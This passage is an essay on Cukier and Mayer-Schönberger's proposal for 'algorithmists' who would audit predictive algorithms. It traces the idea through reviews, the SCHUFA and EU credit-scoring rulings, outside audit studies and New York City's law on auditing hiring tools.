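# The "algorithmist": Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's proposal for a profession to audit algorithms

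## What the 2013 book proposed

Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger published *Big Data: A Revolution That Will Transform How We Live, Work, and Think*, a book for general readers, in 2013. Cukier was then data editor of *The Economist*, and Mayer-Schönberger was professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. Most of the book describes what companies and governments can learn from very large collections of data. Two late chapters discuss the harm this can do and possible remedies, including a new profession. Its members, whom the authors call algorithmists, would review computers' predictions, much as accountants and auditors review a company's books.

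Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger use "big data" to mean something more specific than a large quantity of information. *The Rise of Big Data*, an essay they adapted from the book for *Foreign Affairs*, describes three changes in method. Analysts gather all or nearly all the data on a subject instead of a sample. They tolerate errors in the data because its volume makes up for them. And they often settle for correlations instead of looking for causes. The delivery company UPS, for instance, puts sensors on its vehicles and replaces a part when its heat or vibration matches a pattern that came before earlier breakdowns. The pattern doesn't show what is wrong with the part, but UPS doesn't need to know that to keep its vans on the road.

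### Why a prediction is harder to trace than a rule

The case for algorithmists starts from a difference between predictions about things and predictions about people: it is acceptable not to know the reason for a prediction about a van, but less so when the prediction concerns a person who wants an explanation.

A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. If an autopilot pitches a plane upward when a sensor registers a surge in humidity, an engineer can read the code to find out why. In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, an extract from the book published by the news site Quartz, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argue that big-data analysis will make such decisions much harder to trace. They compare two translation programs. With IBM's Russian-to-English system of 1954, a person could easily see why the software had replaced one word with another. Google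 Translate chooses between "lumière" and "léger" for the English word "light" using statistics from billions of pages, so there is no rule that someone could point to as the reason for its choice.

Their other comparison begins with Cynthia Rudin, a researcher who worked with the New York utility Con Edison. She started with 106 predictors of whether a manhole might catch fire, and she could explain to the company's managers why her program put one site ahead of another. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger then imagine that the system had generated 601 predictors by itself, most of which had very low weights but together made the forecast more accurate. In the simplest kind of model, the computer multiplies each predictor by its weight and adds up the results. If a few weights dominate, a short list of factors, such as old cables and an earlier fire, explains a high score. But when the score comes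 from hundreds of tiny weights, the only faithful explanation is the entire sum, which a manager with a limited budget can't do much with.

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger contrast Rudin's 106 predictors with the 450 million mathematical models that Google tested when it looked for search terms that track influenza. The comparison is loose because the two figures count different things. Rudin's is the number of inputs she started with, while Google's is the number of candidate models it tried before choosing one. As they recount, Google compared the 50 million most common search terms from 2003 to 2008 with official records of flu outbreaks and ended up with 45 terms, such as "headache" and "runny nose". So the winning flu model, whose forecasts later went badly wrong, had fewer inputs than Rudin began with, and a person could read the list in a minute. But nobody could reconstruct why those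 45 terms had beaten the rest, except by saying that they fitted best. The imagined 601 predictors and Google Translate are better examples of the black box that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger fear, a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot trace.

A second difficulty is that a complete trace of a prediction can be a rather poor explanation, even when the model is short and open to inspection. Analysts in the New York mayor's office combined records on 900,000 buildings to decide which complaints about overcrowding most needed an inspector, because illegally subdivided buildings burn more often. They found that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire. The permits don't prevent fires but are correlated with something that does. With this method, inspectors issued orders to vacate on 70 percent of their visits, up from 13 percent.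 But an owner who asked why the city had singled out his building might get a complete trace of the prediction and learn only that he had never applied for a brickwork permit.

### Three risks, and a move away from consent

Untraceability makes other dangers worse. *The Dictatorship of Data*, another article that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger adapted from the book, for MIT Technology Review, names three: big data erodes privacy, it threatens freedom when people use it to predict what someone will do, and it encourages an old habit of trusting numbers more than they deserve.

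Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's second worry, and the least familiar, is that a state or company will penalise people for acts they have not committed. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security began a research project to identify potential terrorists from their vital signs and body language. Police forces in several American cities had bought software that forecast where and when crimes would happen, though it did not yet name suspects. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger think that even a well-meant intervention can amount to a penalty. If social workers visit a teenager because a model predicts she will become pregnant, she may carry a stigma for something she hasn't done.

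Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's main example of overreliance on data is Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. In a later survey of American generals, only 2 percent considered the body count a valid measure, and several described the figures as faked or inflated. The problem was the data and McNamara's faith in them, not a black box, since everyone could see how he reached his conclusions.

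Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger want to change what privacy law regulates. Companies usually tell people what they will do with their data and ask them to agree. In a talk recorded for Big Think, Mayer-Schönberger argued that this fails because much of the value of data lies in later uses that nobody has thought of when it is collected, so people have nothing definite to consent to. He would let companies reuse data without asking again, but they would have to assess the risks of each use and take steps to limit the harm. Companies that did this badly would face legal liability, fines and perhaps criminal prosecution.

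That is a large concession to companies, and it depends on someone being able to tell afterwards whether a company did its assessment properly. A judge who can't follow the model can't determine that. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger present algorithmists chiefly as an answer to the black-box problem, but holding companies accountable would also give them plenty of work.

### What algorithmists would do

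Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier are tentative about the name ("perhaps they will be called" algorithmists) and fairly definite about the job. The new professionals would be experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics. They would take a vow of impartiality and confidentiality, as accountants do. In reviewing a prediction they would ask

- whether the analysts drew on suitable data,
- whether they picked the right algorithms, models and other tools for the job, and
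- whether they read the results correctly.

If someone disputed a decision, algorithmists would have access to the algorithms, statistical methods and data sets behind it. They would be sworn to confidentiality. A company that regards its model as a trade secret might therefore let them examine it, even if it would never publish it.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier proposed that external algorithmists work independently of the organisations they review. They would check whether a prediction was accurate or valid when a court or a regulation required it. Big-data companies could also hire them to audit the company or to certify that a fraud detector or a stock-trading system was sound. Government agencies could consult them on using big data. In lawsuits, they could appear as expert witnesses or serve as court masters, specialists whom a judge appoints to help with technical questions. People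 who believed that a prediction had harmed them could go to an algorithmist, as they would to a lawyer, for help in understanding the decision and appealing against it.

An internal algorithmist would work for the organisation that makes the predictions and check its analyses for integrity and accuracy before they were used. Anyone outside the organisation who felt wronged by an analysis would contact the algorithmist first. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger want internal algorithmists to look after those people's interests as well as the company's, and they accept that this sounds odd for an employee.

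Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger reply that such arrangements already exist. Large financial institutions have surveillance divisions that watch their own staff. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* employed ombudsmen, who took up readers' complaints and often criticised the paper in public. The book's closest parallel comes from Germany, which generally required companies with ten or more people processing personal information to appoint an in-house data-protection representative. Since the 1970s these representatives had developed a professional ethic, with their own conferences and specialist press. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger thought the representatives had managed to be loyal both to their employers and to their duties as impartial reviewers.

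The book models the profession as a whole on accountancy. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger write that in the early twentieth century there was too much financial information for people to make sense of, and the market responded with competing firms of specialists who regulated themselves and raised public confidence in the economy. Law, medicine and engineering had become professions in a similar way when their subjects grew complicated. The proposal relies heavily on the comparison with accountants, which has one obvious gap. An auditor checks a company's books against things that have already happened, such as payments and debts, but there is often no such event to check a prediction about one person against. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

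### A refused mortgage

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger list a rejected loan applicant among the people an external algorithmist might help, along with a patient rejected for surgery and an inmate denied parole. They don't work through her case, but their description of the job is detailed enough to show how it could go. Suppose a bank's model puts her chance of default at 7 percent, and the bank refuses everyone above 5. She complains first to the bank's internal algorithmist, who stands by the result. She then hires an external one, who asks the bank for the model, the statistical method and the data that produced her score.

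The external algorithmist starts with the data sources. The applicant's file may contain missed payments that belong to someone with a similar name, or a debt she cleared years ago. The bank may also have bought data on shopping habits that nobody checked for reliability. If the algorithmist corrects the file, runs the model again and gets 4 percent, the applicant has a clear case for appeal, and the inquiry can stop.

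If the file is right, the algorithmist examines the model. One test is whether about 7 percent of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. Another is whether the data used to build the model included enough people like the applicant. If nearly all of them were salaried employees and she is self-employed, the figure may mean little in her case, even if the model works well on average. The algorithmist might also try a different model that is just as accurate overall. If that one gives her 4 percent, the refusal depends on the bank's choice of model, which the bank may not have realized it was making.

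The algorithmist then examines how the prediction was interpreted. A 7 percent risk of default means that about 93 out of 100 similar applicants would repay the loan, so a loan officer who recorded the applicant as a likely defaulter misread the number. The 5 percent cutoff reflects how much risk the bank wants to carry, and being cautious is not a statistical error. An algorithmist can calculate how many good borrowers the cutoff excludes, but whether that is acceptable is a question for the bank or the law.

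At the end, the applicant has a report, and the algorithmist can testify about it if she sues. *Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions*, Praxagora's review of the book, describes the role in the same way, as a means for individuals to present exculpatory evidence. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger compare the algorithmist to a lawyer, and a lawyer can't order a bank to lend. If the data, the model and the interpretation all hold up, the applicant gets an explanation but not the mortgage. Even the explanation may be limited, because the algorithmist has promised the bank not to reveal how its model works. If the comparison with lawyers extends to fees, she will also have to pay the algorithmist herself.

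### The no-fly list and Senator Kennedy

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger give two real cases in which they think algorithmists could have helped. In the first, they suggest that an algorithmist on the Department of Homeland Security's staff in 2004 might have prevented "a no-fly list so flawed that it included Senator Kennedy".

Edward Kennedy told the Senate Judiciary Committee in August 2004 that he had been on the watch list (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 108-925*). He said an airline agent in Washington had refused to sell him a ticket to Boston and would not tell him why, but a supervisor let him on. The same thing happened on the way back and then three more times, and it continued even after Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, had telephoned to apologise.

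According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iconic Senator Is Suspicious to Zealous Airport Screeners*, a spokesman for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of Homeland Security that oversees airport screening, insisted that Kennedy was not on the no-fly list and never had been. A Homeland Security official who would not be named said that someone with a similar name was on a different list, of "selectees", whom airlines had to search more thoroughly before boarding. Route Fifty's *TSA's no-fly list is broken, so fix it* (2004) adds that a suspect had reportedly used "T. Kennedy" as an alias. The Washington area phone book listed 50 T. Kennedys, not including the senator.

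The official explanation agrees with what is known about the system, though it is also convenient for the officials. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the system worked. The FBI and the intelligence agencies submitted the names of known or suspected terrorists to a centre under the FBI, which merged them into one database. The TSA passed extracts to the airlines, most of which used software to compare passengers' names with the list. The designers of such software have to choose between missing a terrorist whose name someone has misspelled and stopping innocent people with similar names, and they tended to risk stopping innocent people. About half of the tens of thousands of possible matches that agencies sent to the centre between December 2003 and January 2006 involved the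 wrong person.

Kennedy's trouble was almost certainly a name-matching error. Nobody had mined a mass of data and predicted that he was dangerous. The process also wasn't a black box in Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's sense, since officials could say what had gone wrong once somebody senior asked. They kept silent at the ticket counter for reasons of secrecy.

An algorithmist would have helped somewhat. Matching names is a statistical problem, and a reviewer with the right training could have measured the rate of false matches and pressed for the comparison to include birth dates or other details. But a reviewer inside Homeland Security would have found that the FBI's centre kept the list and the airlines did the matching. The TSA already had an ombudsman for complaints, and Asa Hutchinson, a Homeland Security under-secretary, told Senator Kennedy at the hearing that ordinary travellers could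 call that office to clear their names. The department thus had the sort of contact point that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger recommend for companies, but Kennedy still needed weeks to clear his name, even with his staff calling the department repeatedly.

The case fits another part of the book better. *The Dictatorship of Data* cites layers of watch lists and no-fly lists as an example of letting data govern people who have good reason to suspect a mistake. An airline agent does this by turning away one of the most recognisable politicians in America because of a list.

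### Autocomplete and defamation

The second case is Google's autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a user types. People in Japan, France, Germany and Italy had complained that the suggestions beside their names defamed them. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier note that the feature ranks terms largely by how often people have searched for them, and ask who wouldn't be angry to find "convict" or "prostitute" next to their name.

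A German case that ended about two months after the book's American publication is a good test of whether a review would have helped. A company that sold nutritional supplements and its founder, known in the proceedings as R.S., objected that search suggestions on Google's German site linked their names with Scientology and fraud. *Google don't complete* (Wünsch, 2013) reports that Google had won earlier German cases by arguing that its software only reflected what other people typed. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that defence in May 2013. *German court orders changes to Google search hints* (Jordans, 2013) quotes the court's finding that the suggestions wrongly implied "a factual link" between the plaintiffs and the two terms. *Federal Supreme Court* (Dispute Resolution Germany, 2013) records that courts elsewhere had split, with Google winning in Italy in March 2013 and losing in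 Japan in April.

An algorithmist could have audited autocomplete for accuracy beforehand. If many people really had searched for R.S. together with "fraud", the system would have passed, because the suggestion accurately reported their searches. The falsehood arose when a reader took the suggestion as a hint about the man. An algorithmist who took seriously the third part of the job, interpreting results, might have caught this, but would have had to consider how strangers read a search box and what defamation law protects. Neither subject belongs to computer science, mathematics or statistics.

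The case gives much more support to the internal algorithmist's other duty, handling complaints. The court required Google to remove defamatory suggestions once someone notified it of them, DW reported, but not to change its software. Christian Solmecke, a media lawyer whom Wünsch interviewed, expected this to mean a lot of case-by-case work and some hard decisions about whether a suggestion infringed anyone's rights. This is close to the job Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger describe, in which an employee hears from people hurt by the company's predictions and takes their side seriously, although Google acquired the duty in Germany because it lost in court.

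### A market solution that needs the law

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger describe algorithmists as a "market-oriented approach" that may head off more intrusive regulation, and they want the profession to govern itself through a code of conduct. Reviewers soon objected to the self-regulation. Yet the proposal relies on law more than this language suggests. Algorithmists who fell short of the standards of impartiality, confidentiality or competence could be sued under what the authors call tough liability rules, which a profession can't write for itself. External reviews would take place whenever a court order or regulation required them. Even the German data-protection representatives, the authors' best evidence that an insider can be impartial, held their posts because the law required companies to appoint them.

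The proposed profession is therefore a hybrid, and its two parts would probably develop at different speeds. A trading firm that wants customers to trust its software has a reason to pay for a certificate, and a company worried about its reputation might well hire someone to check its models before launch. The refused mortgage applicant is in a weaker position because she needs the bank to open its model and data to someone working for her. A bank that expects to lose the argument has good reason to refuse unless the law compels it.

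## How readers and scholars received the idea

Reviewers of *Big Data* mostly debated larger questions, such as whether correlations could replace causes. Publishers Weekly's *Big Data* (2013), a prepublication trade notice, mentions the new profession only briefly, noting a call for "new career paths for algorithmists". The few writers who took up the proposal asked who could do the job and who would make companies cooperate.

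### Early reviews

Andrew Oram wrote the Praxagora review in May 2013 and disclosed that Cukier had once helped him get an article published. He thought both kinds of algorithmist would be good additions to an organisation, but he had less faith in transparency than Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger did. He argued that algorithms are very complex and that choosing one takes judgment that outsiders find hard to dispute. People who know the rules will also try to game them, which is one reason Google keeps its search ranking secret. Oram would let people see the data about themselves and take their case to an external algorithmist, rather than make banks and insurers reveal how they decide.

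Oram also saw that a reviewer who waits for complaints will miss many decisions. Borrowers know when they have been rejected, but people rarely find out that a marketer chose not to offer them a good deal. While Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger expected data skills to become common, Oram expected a shortage that would let a few rich institutions hire most of the people who had them. If he was right, banks could easily hire algorithmists, but people with complaints against banks might not find one.

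Oram also reported a doubt from Brigitte Piniewski, who thought the job was too big for one person. An algorithmist would need to know enough about fields such as physics and biology to recognise an absurd result, and would also need a scepticism that may be impossible to teach. She wanted that scepticism throughout the organisation, because a single expert could not supply it. Her objection applies more to internal algorithmists than to external ones. An outside firm can put a statistician and a biologist on the same audit, but a company that has appointed one person to question its predictions may feel that nobody else needs to question them.

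The geographer Rob Kitchin was much less friendly. In *Review of Big Data* (2013), on his blog The View from the Blue House, he accused Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger of pushing a business-friendly line on self-regulation without adequately setting out the pros and cons. He added in a comment that readers could easily mistake the book for the work of someone at IBM. Kitchin doesn't mention algorithmists by name, but his criticism clearly applies to a profession that governs itself through a code of conduct. His complaint is mostly fair. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger do back up the code with liability rules, but they defend the in-house reviewer mainly by pointing out that similar posts already exist, rather than by weighing the arguments.

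Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who later founded a firm that audits algorithms, reviewed the *Foreign Affairs* essay, not the book, in *The Rise of Big Data, Big Brother*. She complained that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had only "pseudo-dealt with" regulation, by discussing market dominance, and had said nothing about how to protect privacy. She didn't discuss algorithmists, but one of her remarks about Robert McNamara's body counts applies to them. She wrote that choosing a measure of success is a political decision made by the person in charge, "not some quant". An algorithmist at the Pentagon could have reported that officers were inflating the figures, but could not have made McNamara measure something else.

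### Accountants and the question of method

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger modelled their profession on accountancy. *Auditing the Algorithm* (2014), a blog post from the University of Waterloo's centre for information systems assurance (UWCISA), considers how accountants might do the work. It quotes the proposal at length and suggests WebTrust for Certification Authorities as a precedent. Certification authorities issue the cryptographic certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. Few accountants understand the cryptography, but accounting firms audit these companies by checking their controls against a technical standard. The post proposes that accountants and algorithmists write a similar standard together, perhaps under the name "AlgoTrust".

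Under this arrangement, the algorithmists would work out what makes a system sound, and the accountants would check whether a company had such a system. This partly answers Piniewski's objection, since nobody would have to know everything. It helps the refused mortgage applicant less, because a bank can have excellent controls and still be wrong about her.

UWCISA also raised a problem that is easy to miss when comparing algorithmists with accountants. Under the concept of materiality, financial auditors can disregard errors too small to matter. An auditor of algorithms would have to decide how many wrong decisions are too many, and would first need a definition of "wrong" that someone could check objectively. UWCISA's blog did not offer one. UWCISA asked whether the Canadian and American accounting bodies should start drafting a standard and answered "Maybe", since nobody could predict whether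 companies would pay for the service.

Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation, a research group on data protection, raised the same difficulty. He wrote that someone had invented the term "algorithmist" a few years earlier for the person who would fix all the ethical problems of big data, and that he had wondered ever since how they would do it. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger never promised that much, but they told reviewers to examine the data, the model and the interpretation without explaining how. No later statement about algorithmists by either of them has come to light, so they have apparently not answered Abrams's question.

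### Who may see a credit formula

The legal scholar Thomas Dreier examined the proposal more closely than the other reviewers did, and his 2014 reading was nearly the opposite of Kitchin's. He thought Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger were calling for mandatory algorithmists inside and outside companies, modeled mainly on Germany's data-protection officials. The book gives some support to both readings because it draws on both the market and the law.

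Dreier thought most of the book made perfect sense. The authors wanted to guarantee that people are judged on what they have actually done, but their safeguards seemed to him to cover only criminal law, where the state acts against a citizen. They did not explain what should happen when a private company's score harms someone. He considered algorithmists "at least one solution which might provide redress", provided they had the authority to advise or audit when a dispute arose.

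He contrasted this with a ruling by the German Federal Court of Justice on 28 January 2014 in a case against SCHUFA, the credit agency that, in Dreier's view, had a de facto monopoly in Germany. According to Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg (2014), the state's data protection authority, the plaintiff had at first failed to get a car loan because SCHUFA supplied incorrect information about her. The court held that she could find out which data SCHUFA had used but not how it had turned them into a score. It reasoned that a scoring method is valuable because of its predictions, and that competitors could copy the method once they knew the details.

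Dreier objected that the court had ignored SCHUFA's monopoly. A company with hardly any rivals has less reason to fear copying, and borrowers can't easily avoid it by switching lenders. Although Dreier doesn't spell this out, the court's reasoning also leaves room for an algorithmist, since a reviewer sworn to confidentiality wouldn't pass the formula to competitors. The plaintiff may not have needed one, though. Her loan had failed because of incorrect data, and she had a right to see the data.

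Dreier also did not think that every formula should be open. People already accept insurance premiums and air fares that companies calculate from collective data, so he thought it was more useful to ask which situations call for transparency. He wondered whether society would come to tolerate the mistakes of opaque algorithms much as it tolerates road deaths.

European law has since given borrowers more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies could try to avoid these rules by arguing that the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the logic because it didn't know the agency's formula.

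The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in another SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that an agency producing a score is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the agency must then reveal. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The assessment came from the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the company had not given her a proper explanation, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, declared the existing explanation good enough. CK went back to court. The information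 she had received made her credit look very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert because it thought that only an expert could say what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. So that CK could check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The expert's work resembled that of Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's "court master", although nothing in the judgment suggests that the idea came from them.

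The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation, though not necessarily to everything on the expert's list. The company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that duty, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This sensibly avoids the problem of the 601 imagined predictors. But such an explanation leaves a lot out, so someone has to check it against the real calculation.

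If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't make a rule that trade secrets generally take precedence, as Austria had tried to do. So in the EU a public authority or a judge may now inspect a contested credit formula, while the applicant gets an explanation and whatever else they allow. The GDPR requires the authorities' staff to keep what they learn confidential, much as algorithmists would have to. However, the judgment doesn't give CK a right to send in her own expert, which Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had in mind when they compared algorithmists to lawyers.

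The dispute continues in Germany. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the appeal judgments in four cases against SCHUFA, and that a court in Dresden must now rehear the cases. People can demand details of the calculation if a company relied decisively on the score in making its decision. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called this a win for the data collectors, whereas Bergmann (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, saw a stronger right to information. Both have a point, because the plaintiff of 2014 had no such right, but a borrower may struggle to use it when she often won't know how much weight the lender gave her score.

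In March 2026 SCHUFA announced a score meant to be understandable to consumers, with 12 criteria instead of about 100. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that two German news organisations, NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, found that SCHUFA also uses other models, including a separate score for mortgages. Since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026) in *Schufa*. But Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the October rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. The mortgage score is a good reason to agree with her, because a simple public score won't tell mortgage applicants much if their bank used a different one.

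### Rights, or a regulator

Other scholars of the period wanted to give people legal rights against predictions, or to stop bad systems before anyone used them. In *Big Data and Due Process*, Crawford and Schultz (2014) argued that when private companies use big data to judge people, those people should have protections like those of a party in court. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), summarises their scheme as giving people three rights: to be notified that a company has used a prediction about them, to examine the evidence and the logic, and to appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court.

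The right to notice deals with Oram's worry about decisions that nobody hears of, which an algorithmist who waits for complaints would miss. An adjudicator could also overturn a decision that an algorithmist could only criticise. But a judge hearing an appeal would often need someone to explain the model, as the Vienna court did, so the two proposals fit together quite well.

Andrew Tutt wanted the government to act earlier. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs may go on sale. Companies would need the agency's approval before selling or distributing certain classes of new algorithm. Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits over harm would be inadequate for the problems that complex algorithms cause. If he is right, this weakens Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's proposal, which relies on liability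 to keep both companies and algorithmists honest.

Approval before sale suits a system that could do great damage before anyone complained. It is less useful against an error in one person's file, because a bank could still feed that error into a model the regulator had rightly approved.

### The trouble with experts

Danaher doubted that human review could solve the problem at all. He held that public decisions, which a government can force people to obey, are legitimate only if the people affected can understand them and take part in making them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He calls government organised around algorithms "algocracy" and considered human review as one way to live with it.

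He gives two reasons why review may fail. If a system is too complex to interpret, or makes sense only in combination with many other systems, the reviewer won't understand it either. If the system can be interpreted, most citizens and judges will still lack the training to do so. They will have to trust specialists they can't challenge, which would move power from algorithms to an expert elite.

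Danaher considers the reply that societies already defer to experts, since nobody understands the reasons for every decision that affects them. He agrees that they do, but he doesn't think this deference is worth preserving if people can find something better. He also fears that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He discusses giving each person software that explains the other software, but objects that most people would need somebody else to build it, so they would still depend on experts.

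Danaher doesn't discuss algorithmists in that passage, but his dilemma plainly applies to them. I don't think it defeats them.

 

An algorithmist can check some things, such as the applicant's file and the model's record with past borrowers, without understanding the model's inner workings. The worry about an elite is harder to dismiss. A client who distrusts one algorithmist can hire another, but a judge who can't follow the model may have to rely on someone else's account of it.

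Paul de Laat was more willing to rely on experts. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), he starts from the position that everything about an algorithm should be public, then tests it against four objections. Published data sets could leak private information. People could game a published model, and some might suffer stigma if the model used traits such as race or religion. Companies could lose their competitive edge. Many models are so opaque that publishing them would explain little.

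The first three objections persuaded de Laat that only oversight bodies, bound to secrecy, should see everything. He thought people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it, and that the oversight bodies could help ensure they do. The gaming objection is open to dispute. In work on credit scoring that Danaher describes, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale found no credible evidence for it and wanted the public to see how scoring systems work. De Laat's conclusion supports the external algorithmist in substance, although he doesn't cite *Big Data* and has institutions in mind more than a profession.

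He answered the fourth objection by preferring models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate. One of his examples is the work of Cynthia Rudin, the researcher behind the manhole forecasts. She and her colleagues had since built models consisting of short lists of if-then rules, including one that predicts strokes. A bank that used such a list could show a refused applicant the rule that counted against her, and an algorithmist could use the time saved to check whether her data were right.

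## Outside audits of algorithms, from research to law

De Laat wanted oversight bodies to have full access to the systems they checked. In 2014 most of the people checking algorithms were academics who had little access and had to work from what a system did in public.

### Testing without access

Google Flu Trends, the influenza model that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger admired, was unusually easy to check because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes estimates of how many doctor visits are for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared the two sets of figures and found that Google's were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Projecting forward from the CDC's three-week-old figures would have given better estimates.

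They could show that the model was wrong without Google's help, but explaining why was harder. One likely reason is that Google had tried so many search terms against only 1,152 data points that some would almost certainly fit by chance. Google's engineers had already thrown out searches about high school basketball, which rise and fall with the flu because both happen in winter. Another likely reason is that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2012, for example, it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which may have led more of them to search for flu.

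Lazer and colleagues couldn't confirm either explanation. Google had never released its short list of search terms, and the few examples it gave looked misleading.

For most algorithms, no agency publishes the right answers. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues therefore turned to an older way of detecting discrimination, the "audit study", which has little in common with a financial audit except the name. Economists at the US housing department developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common version, researchers send employers equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. The researchers assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in the replies points to the name as the cause.

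Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an online platform. Researchers could read its code, ask users what the platform showed them, or run a script that queries the site repeatedly. They could also create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, or recruit many real people as testers. User surveys depend on memory and can't easily establish causes. Scripts and fake accounts may break a site's terms of service and perhaps American computer-crime law. Sandvig and colleagues preferred real testers, partly because paying people to run the tests appears to be legal even when using a program to run them is not.

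They expected to learn little from reading code. A large platform's code is too complicated to interpret just by reading it, and what it does depends on the data it receives. Reddit had published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers still disagreed about what that part did. This weakens the case for disclosing code alone, but it is less of a problem for the algorithmist, who was also supposed to get the data and could run the model to see what happened.

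A well-designed outside test can show that a system treats two groups differently, but usually not which part of the system is responsible or whether the result for one person is correct. The refused mortgage applicant might learn from such a test that the bank's model treats self-employed people less favorably, but she still wouldn't know whether her file contained somebody else's missed payments.

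Companies can also dispute or obstruct a test that they didn't agree to. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes two cases. When the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, the company behind the program and some academics rejected the statistics. Zaccour and colleagues think better access would have avoided much of the argument. In the other case, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under corporate pressure.

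A company that hires its own auditor can offer more access. Cathy O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, was an early attempt to build a business on such audits. Its work is close to one job that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger gave external algorithmists, which was to certify a system for the company that runs it. But the company can also decide what the auditor sees and whether anyone else reads the report. Lawmakers in New York and Brussels have since tried to take some of those choices away from companies.

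### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer in New York City may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must be an expert with no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, although the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

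The audit has to compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 40 percent, so the impact ratio is 50/50 = 1 for men and 40/50 = 0.8 for women.

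That 0.8 matters because US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be breaking another.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample, which can be a poor guide to who gets hired. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above the median, the auditor would report a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviewed only the top ten, and nine of those were men, the ratio for women measured by interviews would be 1/9, or about 0.11.

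Missing information can distort an audit just as much. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to be in a group succeeded, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, but the lower one assumes they all failed and the higher one that they all succeeded.

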